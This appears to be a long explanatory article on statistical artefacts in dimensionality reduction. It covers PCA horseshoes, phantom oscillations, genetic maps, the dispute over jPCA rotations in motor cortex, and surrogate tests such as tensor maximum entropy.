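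The order of the members along each horseshoe mostly agreed with ratings of how liberal they were, but the plot separated some Republicans with the same rating. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht had each taken the liberal side in 3 of the 20 votes used for one rating, but never in the same vote. They were 125 places apart in the plot's ranking. Diaconis and colleagues concluded that the order along a horseshoe can be meaningful even though the method produces the bend. A follow-up by Jan de Leeuw helped explain why the shape is so common. For a broad class of matrices, the first eigenvector rises steadily and the second has a single peak, and plotting two such sequences against each other always gives an arch.

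Ecologists similarly treat the gradient behind a horseshoe as real and the bend as a nuisance, and they have standard methods for removing the bend. In a survey of Belgium divided into 10 km squares, for example, a strong horseshoe closely followed altitude.

Biologists who study gene activity in single cells have argued that the horseshoe is a meaningful pattern and not an artefact. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* found that it appears when cells can be sorted so that high gene activity forms a continuous band along the diagonal of the data matrix, and that it disappears in simulated data with separate blocks instead. This is compatible with the ecologists' view, because a horseshoe is evidence that the items change gradually along some order, but not that anything turns back halfway.

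### Waves on maps of human genes

The same effect occurred in two dimensions in population genetics. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped the principal components of gene frequencies across continents and interpreted the gradients and peaks as traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that similar patterns arise without any such migrations, as long as people mostly have children with others from nearby.

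Genetic similarity then falls with distance, and the blog post *Sines of expansion* (2008) explained that this makes the components sines and cosines. On a square map, the first two components are perpendicular gradients, and later ones have peaks and saddles. The patterns also appear in greenish warblers, a bird species whose populations form a ring.

According to *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues explained six components in their early maps as expansions without testing them against a null hypothesis. Robert Sokal and colleagues then found apparent trends in spatially random data. Cavalli-Sforza's group replied that Sokal's sampling locations were extremely irregular. Novembre and Stephens made a stronger case than Sokal because their null model kept the similarity between neighbours found in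 real populations.

Their result leaves open whether the migrations happened. *Sines of expansion* concluded only that PCA maps are a poor way to judge the question, and added that PCA remains useful for correcting studies of genes and disease for differences in ancestry. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* describes later work by François and colleagues, who simulated farmers spreading across Europe with different amounts of interbreeding with local hunter-gatherers. Although an expansion did occur in these simulations, the PCA gradient often ran perpendicular to its direction, because some gene variants become common by chance at the advancing front.

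Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, proposed a way to keep using the maps. They combined PCA with a statistical model of how similarity falls with distance, to correct for this effect when estimating population structure.

### Why cross-validation misses the effect

In ordinary cross-validation, the analyst fits the components on part of the data and measures how much variance they explain in the rest. Shinn showed that phantom oscillations pass this test. The held-out signals are as smooth as the others and have the same covariances, so the same waves explain their variance too. Cross-validation can show that a pattern arose by chance in one sample, but a phantom oscillation recurs in every sample.

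Shinn therefore recommended other procedures for detecting phantom oscillations. Several checks also follow from the mathematics, such as changing the length of the recording, which would not change the period of a real oscillation. Suppose a signal's autocorrelation decays exponentially, falling to 37% in one decay time. If the recording lasts one decay time, the first component completes 0.58 of a cycle, so its period is about 1.71 decay times. In a recording half as long, the period shrinks to about 0.92 decay times.

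Another check is to randomise the phases of each unit separately, which gives surrogates that are as smooth as the real signals and contain the same phantom waves. If the real components have the same shapes as those of the surrogates and explain no more variance, the waves are an expected by-product of smoothness. But these surrogates also preserve any real rhythm within a single unit. To test whether individual units oscillate, the analyst can compare each unit's spectrum with those of AR(1) surrogates, as in the dispute over attention.

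### A helix in a network trained on atomic nuclei

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors the networks learned for successive numbers formed a helix in the first three principal components. The researchers considered phantom oscillations when defending this finding.

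They first argued that a few components were enough to preserve most of the networks' accuracy. They kept the leading components, set the others to zero and passed the result through the rest of the network. This shows that the network can rely on those directions, but it does not rule out a phantom oscillation, because the leading components of any smooth curve contain most of the information about where a point lies on it.

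The shapes themselves are better evidence. Phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, and slower waves explain more variance. A regular helix with several turns needs two components with the same frequency, and smoothness along an open line would not normally produce such a pair. Smoothness also produces mainly slow waves, but the plots separated even from odd proton numbers, which is the fastest alternation possible on a sequence of whole numbers.

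Kitouni and colleagues also fitted a helix to the points and changed its dimensions. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. The predictions therefore depend on the geometry, although the fit used only the part of the plot that looked most like a helix. Kitouni and colleagues compared the patterns with what they would expect from noise. A stricter test would generate random vectors that vary as smoothly with the number of protons or neutrons as the learned ones do, then fit a helix to the most helix-like part of each surrogate.

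### More flexible methods can also mislead

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, points out that researchers had already found wave-like components in photographs in the early 1990s. Very different signals can share the same slow variation, and PCA then gives them similar components. Dyer and Kording therefore describe a result from any dimensionality reduction method as "compatible with a large family of potential realities".

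Dyer and Kording suggested using more flexible models that better match how the data arose, such as ones that recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. This should help with shifted bumps, where ordinary PCA needs many components to describe one shape. But they warned that flexible models can also fit accidental details, and that large models may predict brain activity well but be hard to interpret. One of their examples was jPCA, which finds the planes in which a set of trajectories rotates most strongly. Other researchers had shown that it can find rotations even in data with no rotational dynamics.

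## Rotations in the motor cortex and the dispute over what they show

Neuroscientists developed jPCA to analyse recordings from the motor cortex, a brain region that helps control voluntary movement, in monkeys reaching for targets. They have disagreed ever since about how to interpret the results. On the older, representational view, each neuron's firing rate stands for some feature of the movement, such as the velocity of the hand. On the dynamical view, the neurons' joint activity at one moment largely determines their activity at the next, much as a pendulum's position and velocity determine its swing. The Simons Foundation (2020) dates the dynamical view to 1992 and notes that it was difficult to test without recordings from populations of neurons.

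Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, reported that motor cortex activity rotates during a reach, and took this as support for the dynamical view. The dispute that followed mixed three questions: whether the rotation is in the data, whether simpler features of the data already imply it, and whether it identifies the mechanism that produces the movement.

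### From firing rates to six components

Four monkeys learned to wait for a signal and then reach for a target on a screen, either in a straight line or around barriers. Churchland and colleagues recorded 469 neurons with single electrodes and another 364 units (single neurons or small groups) with implanted arrays. They obtained nine datasets with 27 to 108 conditions each, where a condition is one kind of reach. They prepared each dataset in four steps:

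1. They averaged each neuron's firing rate over many trials of the same condition and smoothed it with a bell-shaped window of 20 or 24 milliseconds.
2. They rescaled the neurons so that the most active ones would not dominate.
3. At every moment, they subtracted each neuron's mean across conditions.
4. They ran PCA and kept the first six scores for a period of 200 milliseconds, starting just before the rapid change in activity that precedes movement.

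The third step removes what all reaches have in common. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, describe this shared part as the largest component of the population's response during arm movements. Churchland and colleagues removed it because a rotation identical in every condition gives only one view of the process and could easily have a trivial cause. They wanted to see whether different starting points led to different trajectories that all followed the same rule.

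### How jPCA finds a rotation

Let x(t) be the six scores at time t. jPCA looks for a single 6 × 6 matrix M that predicts, for all times and conditions, how the scores are changing:

dx/dt = Mx

Ordinary regression finds the best M, which has 36 free entries. jPCA also fits a restricted version that must be skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. This leaves zeros on the diagonal and only 15 free entries. In two dimensions, such a matrix has a single free number ω, and the equation becomes

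dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁

The solutions circle the origin at ω radians per second. In any number of dimensions, a skew-symmetric M makes the velocity perpendicular to the position, so a trajectory can turn but stays at a constant distance from the origin.

The eigenvalues of this 2 × 2 matrix are the imaginary numbers iω and −iω. A 6 × 6 skew-symmetric matrix has three such pairs, and the eigenvectors of each pair define a plane with its own speed of rotation. jPCA plots the data in the plane with the fastest rotation.

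Like PCA, jPCA returns an answer for any dataset, so the analyst needs to measure how well the rotation fits. R² is the share of the variation in dx/dt that a fit explains. Churchland and colleagues divided the R² of the skew-symmetric fit by the R² of the unrestricted linear fit. A ratio near 1 means that rotation explains nearly all the variation that any linear rule can explain, but that may be a small share of the total. If the two fits explain 18% and 20% of the variation, the ratio is 0.9 even though no linear rule explains the other 80%.

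### The rotations and their first controls

In the first jPCA plane, the trajectories turned in the same direction for all conditions, even for reaches in opposite directions. This plane captured 28% of the variance on average, about as much as the plane of the second and third principal components (29%). Two or three planes with rotations at different frequencies together captured 50 to 70%. jPCA only rotates the axes within the space of the first six components, so any pattern found in its planes is already present in those components.

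Churchland and colleagues also compared fast and slow reaches in two monkeys. If neurons track hand velocity, their activity should change faster when the hand moves faster, but the fitted rotations were slightly slower for the fast reaches (8.8 versus 9.8 radians per second in one monkey and 12.2 versus 13.5 in the other). At these speeds, activity rotates about 100 to 155 degrees in 200 milliseconds. Over a longer period, the rotations lasted 1 to 1.5 cycles.

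Several controls suggested that jPCA does not find such rotations in all data. The rotations disappeared when the researchers shuffled responses among conditions. They were also weak or inconsistent in recordings from the arm muscles and in two populations of simulated neurons, one responding to the hand's velocity and speed and the other to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). By contrast, a simulation built from two oscillations, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second in one dataset, produced rotations like the real ones. Sums of such oscillations also matched the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Churchland and colleagues proposed that the brain could build non-rhythmic movements from brief rhythmic patterns.

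These results largely answer the first question, because a pattern that accounts for 28% of the variance in a simple projection is in the data. The shuffles and simulations are relevant to the second question, but each rules out only the alternative it represents.

### Neurons that track velocity with different delays

The simulated neurons all responded to the hand's movement with the same delay, whereas real neurons' delays vary. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) instead simulated 200 neurons that followed hand velocity in 13 directions with varied delays. The standard deviation of the delays was 72 milliseconds, close to the 70 found in an earlier experiment. The neurons did not influence one another, yet jPCA found clear rotations.

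The mathematics of shifted signals explains why. Suppose neuron n prefers the direction θ_n and responds with delay τ_n. After the analyst subtracts the mean across conditions, its response to a reach in direction θ is proportional to

cos(θ − θ_n) z(t − τ_n)

where z is the bell-shaped speed of the hand. As with the small time shifts in the vibration experiment, the unequal delays turn this single rise and fall into a loop. For a reach in the opposite direction, the cosine changes sign, so the loop is reflected through the origin. In a plane, this reflection leaves the direction of rotation unchanged. So the finding that opposite reaches rotate in the same direction, which seemed to favour the dynamical view, also follows from velocity tuning with unequal delays.

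Shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron destroyed the rotations in this model and in a version of Churchland and colleagues' oscillation model, so the shuffle could not be used to distinguish the two models. Michaels and colleagues therefore designed a stricter null model. They first shuffled the conditions within each neuron, then swapped pairs of conditions until the covariances between neurons were at least 95% similar to the originals. Each surrogate contains every neuron's original time courses but assigns them to different conditions. The test statistic was the ratio of the two R² values.

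| Data | R² ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tuning with unequal delays | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Tuning to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, with unequal delays | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Two oscillations | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Trained recurrent network | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

The ratio alone would have been misleading, because both tuning models scored higher than the monkey recordings. The models had an advantage, since Michaels and colleagues analysed the whole simulated movement but only 200 milliseconds of the recordings. The surrogates separated the cases because a velocity-tuned neuron's response has the same time course in every condition and varies only in strength, so many shuffles of the conditions leave the delays visible. In the oscillation model, the timing of each neuron's response varies across conditions in coordination with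 the other neurons, and shuffling breaks that coordination.

The ratio for the monkey data was 4.1 standard deviations above the surrogates' mean. Michaels and colleagues used b/m as their p-value, but with 1,000 surrogates the corrected formula would still give just under 0.001. The test usually needed more than 30 neurons and 8 conditions to reach significance.

The test would also miss a true dynamical system if all conditions started their oscillations at the same phase, so Michaels and colleagues recommended it only as an additional control. The surrogates also do not keep the similarity between conditions, such as the similar responses to two neighbouring directions. Tensor maximum entropy, which researchers later applied to the same question, also matches this similarity.

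### Sorting the neurons by when they fire

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, took one of the original datasets, with 218 neurons and 108 conditions, and sorted the neurons by when their average response peaked. The plot showed a wave of activity passing from the neurons that peaked early to those that peaked late.

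Sorting smooth signals by peak time produces a diagonal band even if the signals are random, so the band alone is weak evidence. The order also persisted, with some variation, in the individual conditions, which is stronger evidence. Each condition contributes less than 1% to the average used for sorting, so the sorting can't explain why the order appears in individual conditions.

Lebedev and colleagues then divided the neurons into thirds that were active early, midway and late, and plotted the three average responses against one another. Every condition traced a similar curved path, and shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron hardly changed the paths. The first three principal components also remained curved after shuffling. A rotation can therefore arise simply because different neurons are active at different times.

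This rotation differs somewhat from the one Churchland and colleagues had reported, because Lebedev and colleagues' curves included the response that all conditions share. The original analysis had removed that response before looking for rotations. Shuffling conditions within a neuron leaves it intact, since the neuron's average across conditions does not change. When Lebedev and colleagues ran standard jPCA on the shuffled data, the result was noise.

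### Why the circles vanished and came back

Lebedev and colleagues attributed this failure to the subtraction step. In their simplest example, half the neurons follow a sine and half a cosine in every condition. The population's activity rotates, but subtracting the mean across conditions leaves zero, so jPCA has nothing to fit.

The shuffled recordings were a milder case. Shuffling had made the population's response much the same in every condition, and subtraction removed that common response. Each neuron's remaining activity was unrelated to that of the others, so a single matrix M could describe almost none of it. When Lebedev and colleagues skipped the subtraction, the circles reappeared.

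They could also bring the circles back while keeping the subtraction, by delaying the responses of all neurons by 100 milliseconds in half the conditions. If w_n(t) is the shared response of neuron n and δ is the delay, subtraction now leaves

±½[w_n(t) − w_n(t − δ)]

with a plus sign for one half of the conditions and a minus sign for the other. Each neuron's remaining signal still occurs at its own time, so the sequence survives and jPCA finds two sets of trajectories that start on opposite sides and rotate in the same direction.

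The same thing happened in a simulation with no features specific to the motor cortex. Each of 218 neurons produced a Gaussian bump one millisecond after the previous neuron, forming a wave, with a random height in each of 108 conditions. Standard jPCA returned noise when the wave began at the same time in every condition, but circles when it began 150 milliseconds later in half of them. When all neurons peaked together, jPCA returned no circles, whatever the starting times.

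A sequence therefore produces rotations after subtraction if the conditions also differ in some way that the neurons share. The difference can be a delay, as here, or a preferred direction, as in the velocity model. It can also be a change in the strength of the whole wave, because subtraction then leaves a scaled copy of the wave, sometimes inverted. Random differences that are unrelated across neurons do not produce rotations.

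Lebedev and colleagues called the subtraction arbitrary, pointing out that nobody would study weights on springs by subtracting the average motion over different weights and stiffnesses. This objection is right if each condition has its own dynamics. But if all conditions follow the same linear rule, dx/dt = Mx + u(t), with the same outside input u(t), their differences from the mean obey dx/dt = Mx. The subtraction then removes the input and isolates the dynamics. Churchland and colleagues hypothesized that the rule is the same for all reaches.

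Another of their demonstrations is less persuasive. They used regression to produce a circle and a figure of eight from the 218 firing rates, and both fits held for conditions left out of the regression. But when neurons fire in sequence, their rates indicate how much time has passed, and a weighted sum of enough such rates can produce almost any curve. jPCA has much less freedom, because it must describe six components in all conditions with one 15-parameter rule.

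### Are real responses too varied for a sequence?

Vyas and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2012 study, accepted that sequences can produce features resembling rotations but, citing the test by Michaels and colleagues, argued that these differ from those in real data. They also argued that a fixed sequence does not describe single neurons well, because the activity of many neurons rises and falls several times and peaks at different times in different conditions.

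They added that complex responses do not always produce rotations. *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex during reaching* (Lara, Cunningham and Churchland, 2018) compared the motor cortex with the supplementary motor area, which lies upstream of it. Neurons in both areas had complex responses during reaching, but Vyas and colleagues report that only the motor cortex showed rotations.

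Lebedev's answer, *Rotational dynamics versus sequence-like responses*, presented new analyses of recorded populations. Many neurons' responses did keep the same shape and timing across arm movements. Other neurons' responses varied, but their variance across conditions also peaked in sequence, and both groups contributed to the rotations that jPCA found. The answer described sequences and the dynamical framework as compatible in principle, but did not settle what researchers can conclude from low-dimensional plots.

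By this point both sides accepted that the rotations are in the data and that sequences of activity can contribute to them, but they still disagreed about how much of the rotation a simple sequence explains. The test by Michaels and colleagues is the best evidence here that a simple sequence does not explain all of it, since the simple sequences in Lebedev and colleagues' simulations lack the condition-specific timing that the test detects. Neither set of simulations included fast and slow reaches, so they also leave the nearly constant speed of rotation unexplained.

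### Travelling waves

Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, developed the sequence account mathematically. They described the activity as a travelling wave, in which neuron j peaks at time a + bj. If only neighbouring neurons in the order are correlated, with correlation ρ, the matrix of correlations between neurons is a Toeplitz matrix with eigenvectors proportional to

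sin(jkπ/(N + 1)), for neurons j = 1, …, N and component k

These are the same kind of waves that PCA finds in smooth signals, except that they run across the sorted neurons instead of across time. Kuzmina and colleagues concluded that a travelling wave is sufficient but not necessary for a rotation in a single condition. For several conditions to rotate together, the differences between conditions must be large compared with the variation among neurons within each condition. On this view, a shuffle destroys rotations because it adds variation within the conditions.

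They also proposed the gyration number, which measures rotation without first reducing the data with PCA. It is computed from the matrix A, the sum of (dx/dt)xᵀ over all times and conditions, where x now contains the activity of all the neurons. The imaginary part of A's leading pair of eigenvalues, divided by the total size of all the eigenvalues, measures rotation. The real part, divided in the same way, measures growth or decay. In 59 recordings from five experiments, the imaginary part was larger than the real part for most datasets with reported rotations, but not for two of three shuffled versions of the 2012 data.

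The gyration number is less informative when activity starts at a baseline and returns to it. By the product rule, A plus its transpose equals the change in xxᵀ from the start of the recording to the end. If activity returns to its baseline, this change is zero, so A is skew-symmetric and its eigenvalues are imaginary whatever produced the activity. The result can then measure only how much of the motion goes around in a loop, and how much of that lies in one plane. A window that ends mid-movement, such as Churchland and colleagues' 200 milliseconds, does not guarantee this.

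Kuzmina and colleagues reported that the wave model fitted all the datasets well. But they fitted the model's bump separately to each neuron in each condition, so a good fit shows that each response resembles a single bump, not that the neurons respond in a fixed order. They also acknowledged that the model leaves out neurons whose activity rises and falls several times. The evidence that waves are enough to cause rotations is therefore stronger than the evidence that waves fully describe activity in the motor cortex.

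### No clear rotation when monkeys grasp

If smoothing, averaging and jPCA were enough to produce strong rotations, any recording from the motor cortex should show them. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) studied grasping in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*. Their monkeys kept their arms still and shaped one hand to grasp objects that a robot brought towards it. The researchers grouped 35 combinations of object and orientation into eight conditions and compared the results with reaching data from two other monkeys.

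Individual neurons had varied responses in both tasks, but the rotations were weak or absent in grasping. Linear rules of any kind predicted the changes in activity far less well in grasping than in reaching. The difference remained when Suresh and colleagues used equally small samples of neurons for both tasks and when they varied the smoothing window from 5 to 40 milliseconds.

They also measured tangling, which is high when the population passes through nearly the same state twice but then moves in different directions. A system that follows its own fixed rule should have low tangling, because its current state determines where it goes next. During reaching, motor cortex activity was much less tangled than arm movement. During grasping, it was at least as tangled as hand movement and about as tangled as activity in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the sense of body position.

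This makes it unlikely that jPCA alone produced the rotations in reaching. Either a sequence or a dynamical mechanism could still explain them, because neurons may fire in a fixed order during reaching but in an order that varies between grasps, as Kuzmina and colleagues suggested. Suresh and colleagues could not rule out dynamics with more dimensions than they could detect from 37 to 58 neurons per dataset, or stronger input from other brain areas during grasping.

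Rotations can still depend on how the data are processed. When Kuzmina and colleagues reanalysed the grasping data, widening the smoothing window from 10 to 20 milliseconds made rotations appear in the somatosensory cortex. A single jPCA plot is therefore weak evidence for or against rotations, though this finding does not contradict the result for the motor cortex.

### From a rotation to a mechanism

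Even a rotation that no simple sequence can explain leaves the third question open. Lebedev and colleagues pointed out that jPCA would find rotations in neurons pooled from different monkeys, as long as the neurons fired at different times. Neurons in different monkeys cannot drive one another. For seven of the nine original datasets, the researchers recorded with single electrodes and combined the averages afterwards, so those data contain little information about how the neurons influence each other on a given trial.

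Sequential activity doesn't rule out a dynamical system either. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021) trained a recurrent neural network, in which units feed their outputs back to one another, and found strong rotations with jPCA. They called the rotations a "by-product" of units becoming active in sequence. But the network is a dynamical system by construction, and its connections help produce the sequence.

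The evidence for the representational view has the same weakness. Michaels and colleagues trained a recurrent network to produce the hand velocities for 13 reaches. Its units had no stable preferred directions, yet a model of velocity tuning explained 63% of the variance in their activity on average. The standard method for reading movement direction from tuned neurons also worked well. The fitted delays differed between units, although no such fixed delays were built into the network. A researcher who tested only for tuning would have found it in a system that did not use it as a basic component.

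Churchland and colleagues had written that the circuit behind the rotations was unclear and might include the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain. They could rule out sensory feedback from the moving arm only for about the first 150 milliseconds, before the hand moves. Later researchers found rotations in artificial networks without recurrent connections. Nevertheless, the dynamical view "now permeates systems neuroscience", according to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*.

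Experiments that interfere with the circuit can test its mechanism more directly than a better fit to the same averages can. Vyas and colleagues cite work showing that the motor cortex needs continuous input from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to generate the patterns for skilled movements. They write that future work would have to separate the contribution of such inputs from that of dynamics within the motor cortex.

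## Surrogates that keep the covariances: prefrontal and motor cortex retested

The surrogates that Michaels and colleagues built for the motor cortex keep each neuron's time courses and most of the covariance between neurons, but not the similarity between conditions. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, wanted surrogates that match the data in all three respects. Neuroscientists already knew from studies of single neurons and pairs of neurons that activity changes smoothly over time, neurons vary together, and similar conditions evoke similar responses. Elsayed and Cunningham asked whether the structures reported in whole populations were expected by-products of these features or went beyond them. Cunningham had also co-written the 2012 study that reported rotations in the motor cortex, so the new test could have undermined his own finding.

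### Two ways a shuffle can mislead

Elsayed and Cunningham began with two toy examples. In the first, the proposed structure captured 99% of the variance in the data but only 61% after a plain shuffle. The shuffle had produced a false positive, because when the surrogates kept the simpler features of the data, the structure captured at least as much variance in about a third of them as in the data (P = 0.34).

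For example, in the pair of units with a covariance of 0.8, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance. Shuffling the conditions separately for each unit brings the covariance close to zero, and the first component then explains little more than 50%. This drop shows only that the units were correlated, which the analyst already knew. In surrogates with the same covariance, the first component explains 90% again.

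The second toy example shows that a poor null can exaggerate the evidence even for a correct conclusion. The structure did go beyond the simpler features, but using the shuffle as the null would make a researcher too confident of that.

### Three covariance matrices

Let x_tnc be the activity of neuron n at time t in condition c, after removing the means. There are T times, N neurons and C conditions. Elsayed and Cunningham summarised the simpler features in three matrices, each of which sums over the two axes it does not describe:

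- Time: the entry for times t and s is Σ_n,c x_tnc x_snc. This matrix records how smooth the activity is.
- Neurons: the entry for neurons n and m is Σ_t,c x_tnc x_tmc. It records which neurons vary together.
- Conditions: the entry for conditions c and d is Σ_t,n x_tnc x_tnd. It records which conditions evoke similar responses, and so reflects the neurons' tuning.

They used these matrices to build a series of nulls. Type T surrogates keep only the covariances across time, type TN surrogates also keep those across neurons, and type TNC surrogates add those across conditions. Comparing the types shows which features contribute to a structure. If type T surrogates score as high as the data, smoothness over time is enough to explain the result. If scores rise sharply from TN to TNC, tuning explains much of the result.

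Elsayed and Cunningham proposed making such surrogates either by reusing the recorded responses or by drawing new ones from a probability distribution.

### Corrected Fisher randomisation

The first method starts with a shuffle, in the tradition of the statistician Ronald Fisher, and then repairs the damage:

1. For each neuron separately, shuffle the conditions but leave each time course intact. This keeps the neuron's smooth responses and breaks its relation to other neurons.
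2. Replace each neuron's activity with a weighted sum of all the shuffled neurons' activity. Choose the weights so that the covariances of the result are as close as possible to those of the real data.
3. Compute the test statistic on the result, then repeat from a new shuffle.

The second step is possible because many sets of weights restore the covariances between neurons. Suppose the shuffled neurons have covariance matrix S and the real ones have covariance matrix R. The weights

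K = R^½ Q S^(−½)

give the covariance matrix KSKᵀ = R for any rotation matrix Q. The analyst can therefore vary Q to match the other covariances without disturbing those between neurons.

The weights mix the neurons, so a surrogate neuron no longer has the time course of any one recorded neuron.

### Tensor maximum entropy

The second method, tensor maximum entropy (TME), draws surrogates from a probability distribution instead of reusing the recorded responses. Entropy measures how spread out, or unpredictable, a distribution is. TME uses the highest-entropy distribution with the required means and covariances, which adds as little further structure as possible. *Maximum entropy models as a tool for building precise neural controls*, by Savin and Tkačik, describes the same principle as a general recipe for surrogates.

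When the constraints are means and covariances, the distribution with the highest entropy is Gaussian. Its eigenvectors follow from the three covariance matrices. Let u_i, w_j and q_k be eigenvectors of the time, neuron and condition matrices. Each combination of the three gives one pattern across the whole tensor, with the value

u_i(t) · w_j(n) · q_k(c)

at time t, neuron n and condition c. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the Gaussian, and the variance along each of them is

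v_ijk = 1/(a_i + b_j + c_k)

The constants a_i, b_j and c_k come from the requirement that the surrogates match the three matrices. If λ_i is the eigenvalue of the time matrix for u_i, then

Σ_j,k 1/(a_i + b_j + c_k) = λ_i

Similar equations hold for the neuron and condition eigenvalues, and a computer solves all the equations together. To draw a surrogate, the analyst multiplies each pattern by an independent Gaussian number with variance v_ijk, adds the results and restores the means.

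The denominator is a sum because each matrix constrains one axis of the tensor and adds its own term to the exponent of the Gaussian. The variance is the reciprocal of the sum of these terms.

An example with two times and two neurons shows how TME differs from multiplying the covariances. Suppose the total variance is 100, and both the time matrix and the neuron matrix have eigenvalues of 90 and 10. Multiplying the shares would give the four patterns variances of 81, 9, 9 and 1. TME gives 83.4, 6.6, 6.6 and 3.4. Both sets match the required totals of 90 and 10, but the second has higher entropy because it gives more variance to the weakest pattern.

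The product form also makes the method practical. A recording with 218 neurons, 108 conditions and 20 time steps contains about 471,000 numbers, so its full covariance matrix would have over 200 billion entries. TME needs only 218 + 108 + 20 = 346 constants. The original code is in MATLAB, and a *Python implementation of Tensor Maximum Entropy (TME)* is also available.

TME surrogates match the covariances only on average, and a single surrogate can differ noticeably if the tensor is small. The surrogates are also Gaussian, so their firing rates can be negative, unlike real rates.

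### Readouts in the prefrontal cortex

Elsayed and Cunningham applied the framework to a claim about the prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in memory and decisions. Many of its neurons respond to both the stimulus an animal perceives and the decision it makes. Researchers had reported that weighted sums of the neurons' activity, called readouts, could still separate the two, with one readout mainly following the stimulus and another mainly following the decision.

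The decision readout exceeded what the surrogates produced. The stimulus readout did not, with p-values from 0.28 to 0.72.

The second result is compatible with prefrontal neurons responding to the stimulus. If they do, conditions with similar stimuli evoke similar activity, and this similarity appears in the condition covariances. Type TNC surrogates preserve these covariances, so an analyst who searches the surrogates for a stimulus readout can find one. The readout does exist in the recorded data, and another brain area could use it, but it is not evidence of population-level organisation beyond the known tuning and correlations.

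### Linear dynamics in the motor cortex

The second retest measured how well a single linear rule, dx/dt = Mx, described the changes in the motor cortex population's activity during reaching. The rule fit the recordings better than it fit any type of surrogate, with a reported p-value below 0.001. Surrogates that kept the tuning came closer to the data than the others did, so some of the good fit that had seemed to support a dynamical system comes from the similarity of responses to similar reaches.

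The p-value is smaller than a count of surrogates can justify. Elsayed and Cunningham used 100 surrogates, and if none of them matches the data, the corrected formula gives

p = (0 + 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.0099

A p-value smaller than the number of surrogates allows has to come from another method, such as fitting a curve to the surrogates' scores, which requires an assumption about the curve's tail. A cautious reader can take the result as a p-value of about 0.01, which is still good evidence against the null. Later studies that used 1,000 surrogates could report values just under 0.001.

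The two retests used the same framework but gave different results. This is useful because a null model would be too weak to be informative if it were rejected for every dataset, and too strict if it were rejected for none.

### What a rejection leaves open

Elsayed and Cunningham stressed that researchers have to judge which features count as primary, meaning simple enough for the null to keep. No calculation can settle this choice, which depends on the research question. Tuning, for example, may be a nuisance that the surrogates should preserve in one study and the finding itself in another.

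They also warned that rejecting the null does not prove that the proposed structure exists, and failing to reject it does not rule the structure out. A real dynamical system makes activity smooth and neurons correlated, so a null that keeps these features already includes some of the system's effects. The test can detect only effects beyond those.

In the case of rotations, the mathematics of TME shows what can be left over. The covariance in a surrogate between neuron n at time t and neuron m at time s, within condition c, is

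Σ_i,j,k v_ijk u_i(t) u_i(s) w_j(n) w_j(m) q_k(c)²

Swapping t and s leaves this expression unchanged, so on average neuron n is no more likely to lead neuron m than to follow it. A rotation needs such a lead. If one score is cos ωt and another is sin ωt, the second repeats the first a quarter of a cycle later. TME surrogates can therefore show consistent rotation only by chance, although chance can produce a good deal of it when there are few conditions and the signals are smooth.

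But neurons that track velocity with different delays also follow one another in a fixed order, so they can score higher than TME surrogates even if they do not influence each other. The test by Michaels and colleagues is better suited to this alternative because its surrogates keep the delays. Recordings from the motor cortex passed both tests, but neither null keeps both the delays and the similarity between conditions.

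Another way to deal with delays is to fit a model that contains them. Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues (2021), in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, studied the burst of activity that follows the end of a sound. They analysed 2,343 cells from three awake mice that heard 16 sounds. For a single sound, the first two principal components traced a circular path, and five components explained 80% of the variance. In their single-cell model, each cell has a fixed time course L_i(t), and a sound s only changes its strength:

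r_i(t) = r_0,i(s) · L_i(t)

This model reproduced the low-dimensional path for a single sound, so a circle of this kind does not require interactions between cells. It failed when Bondanelli and colleagues fitted several sounds together, because different sounds evoked responses in largely perpendicular subspaces. A linear network model, in which cells influence each other, accounted for both the low-dimensional paths and the perpendicular subspaces. The relation between the paths for different sounds was therefore better evidence for a network mechanism than the shape of any one path.

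### Rotations during speech

Other researchers soon used TME to look for rotations during movements other than reaching. In *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* (2019), Stavisky, Willett and colleagues recorded from two men, known as T5 and T8, who had paralysed limbs but could still speak. Each man already had electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. The men repeated ten short words, and Stavisky and colleagues applied jPCA to the activity from 150 milliseconds before the sound began to 100 milliseconds after.

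In T5, a purely rotational rule explained 61% of the variation in how the first six scores changed (R² = 0.61), significantly more than in 1,000 TME surrogates. In T8, it explained only 15%, which the surrogates could match. T5's activity between hearing the word and speaking also failed the test, so the method did not find rotations in every stretch of his recordings.

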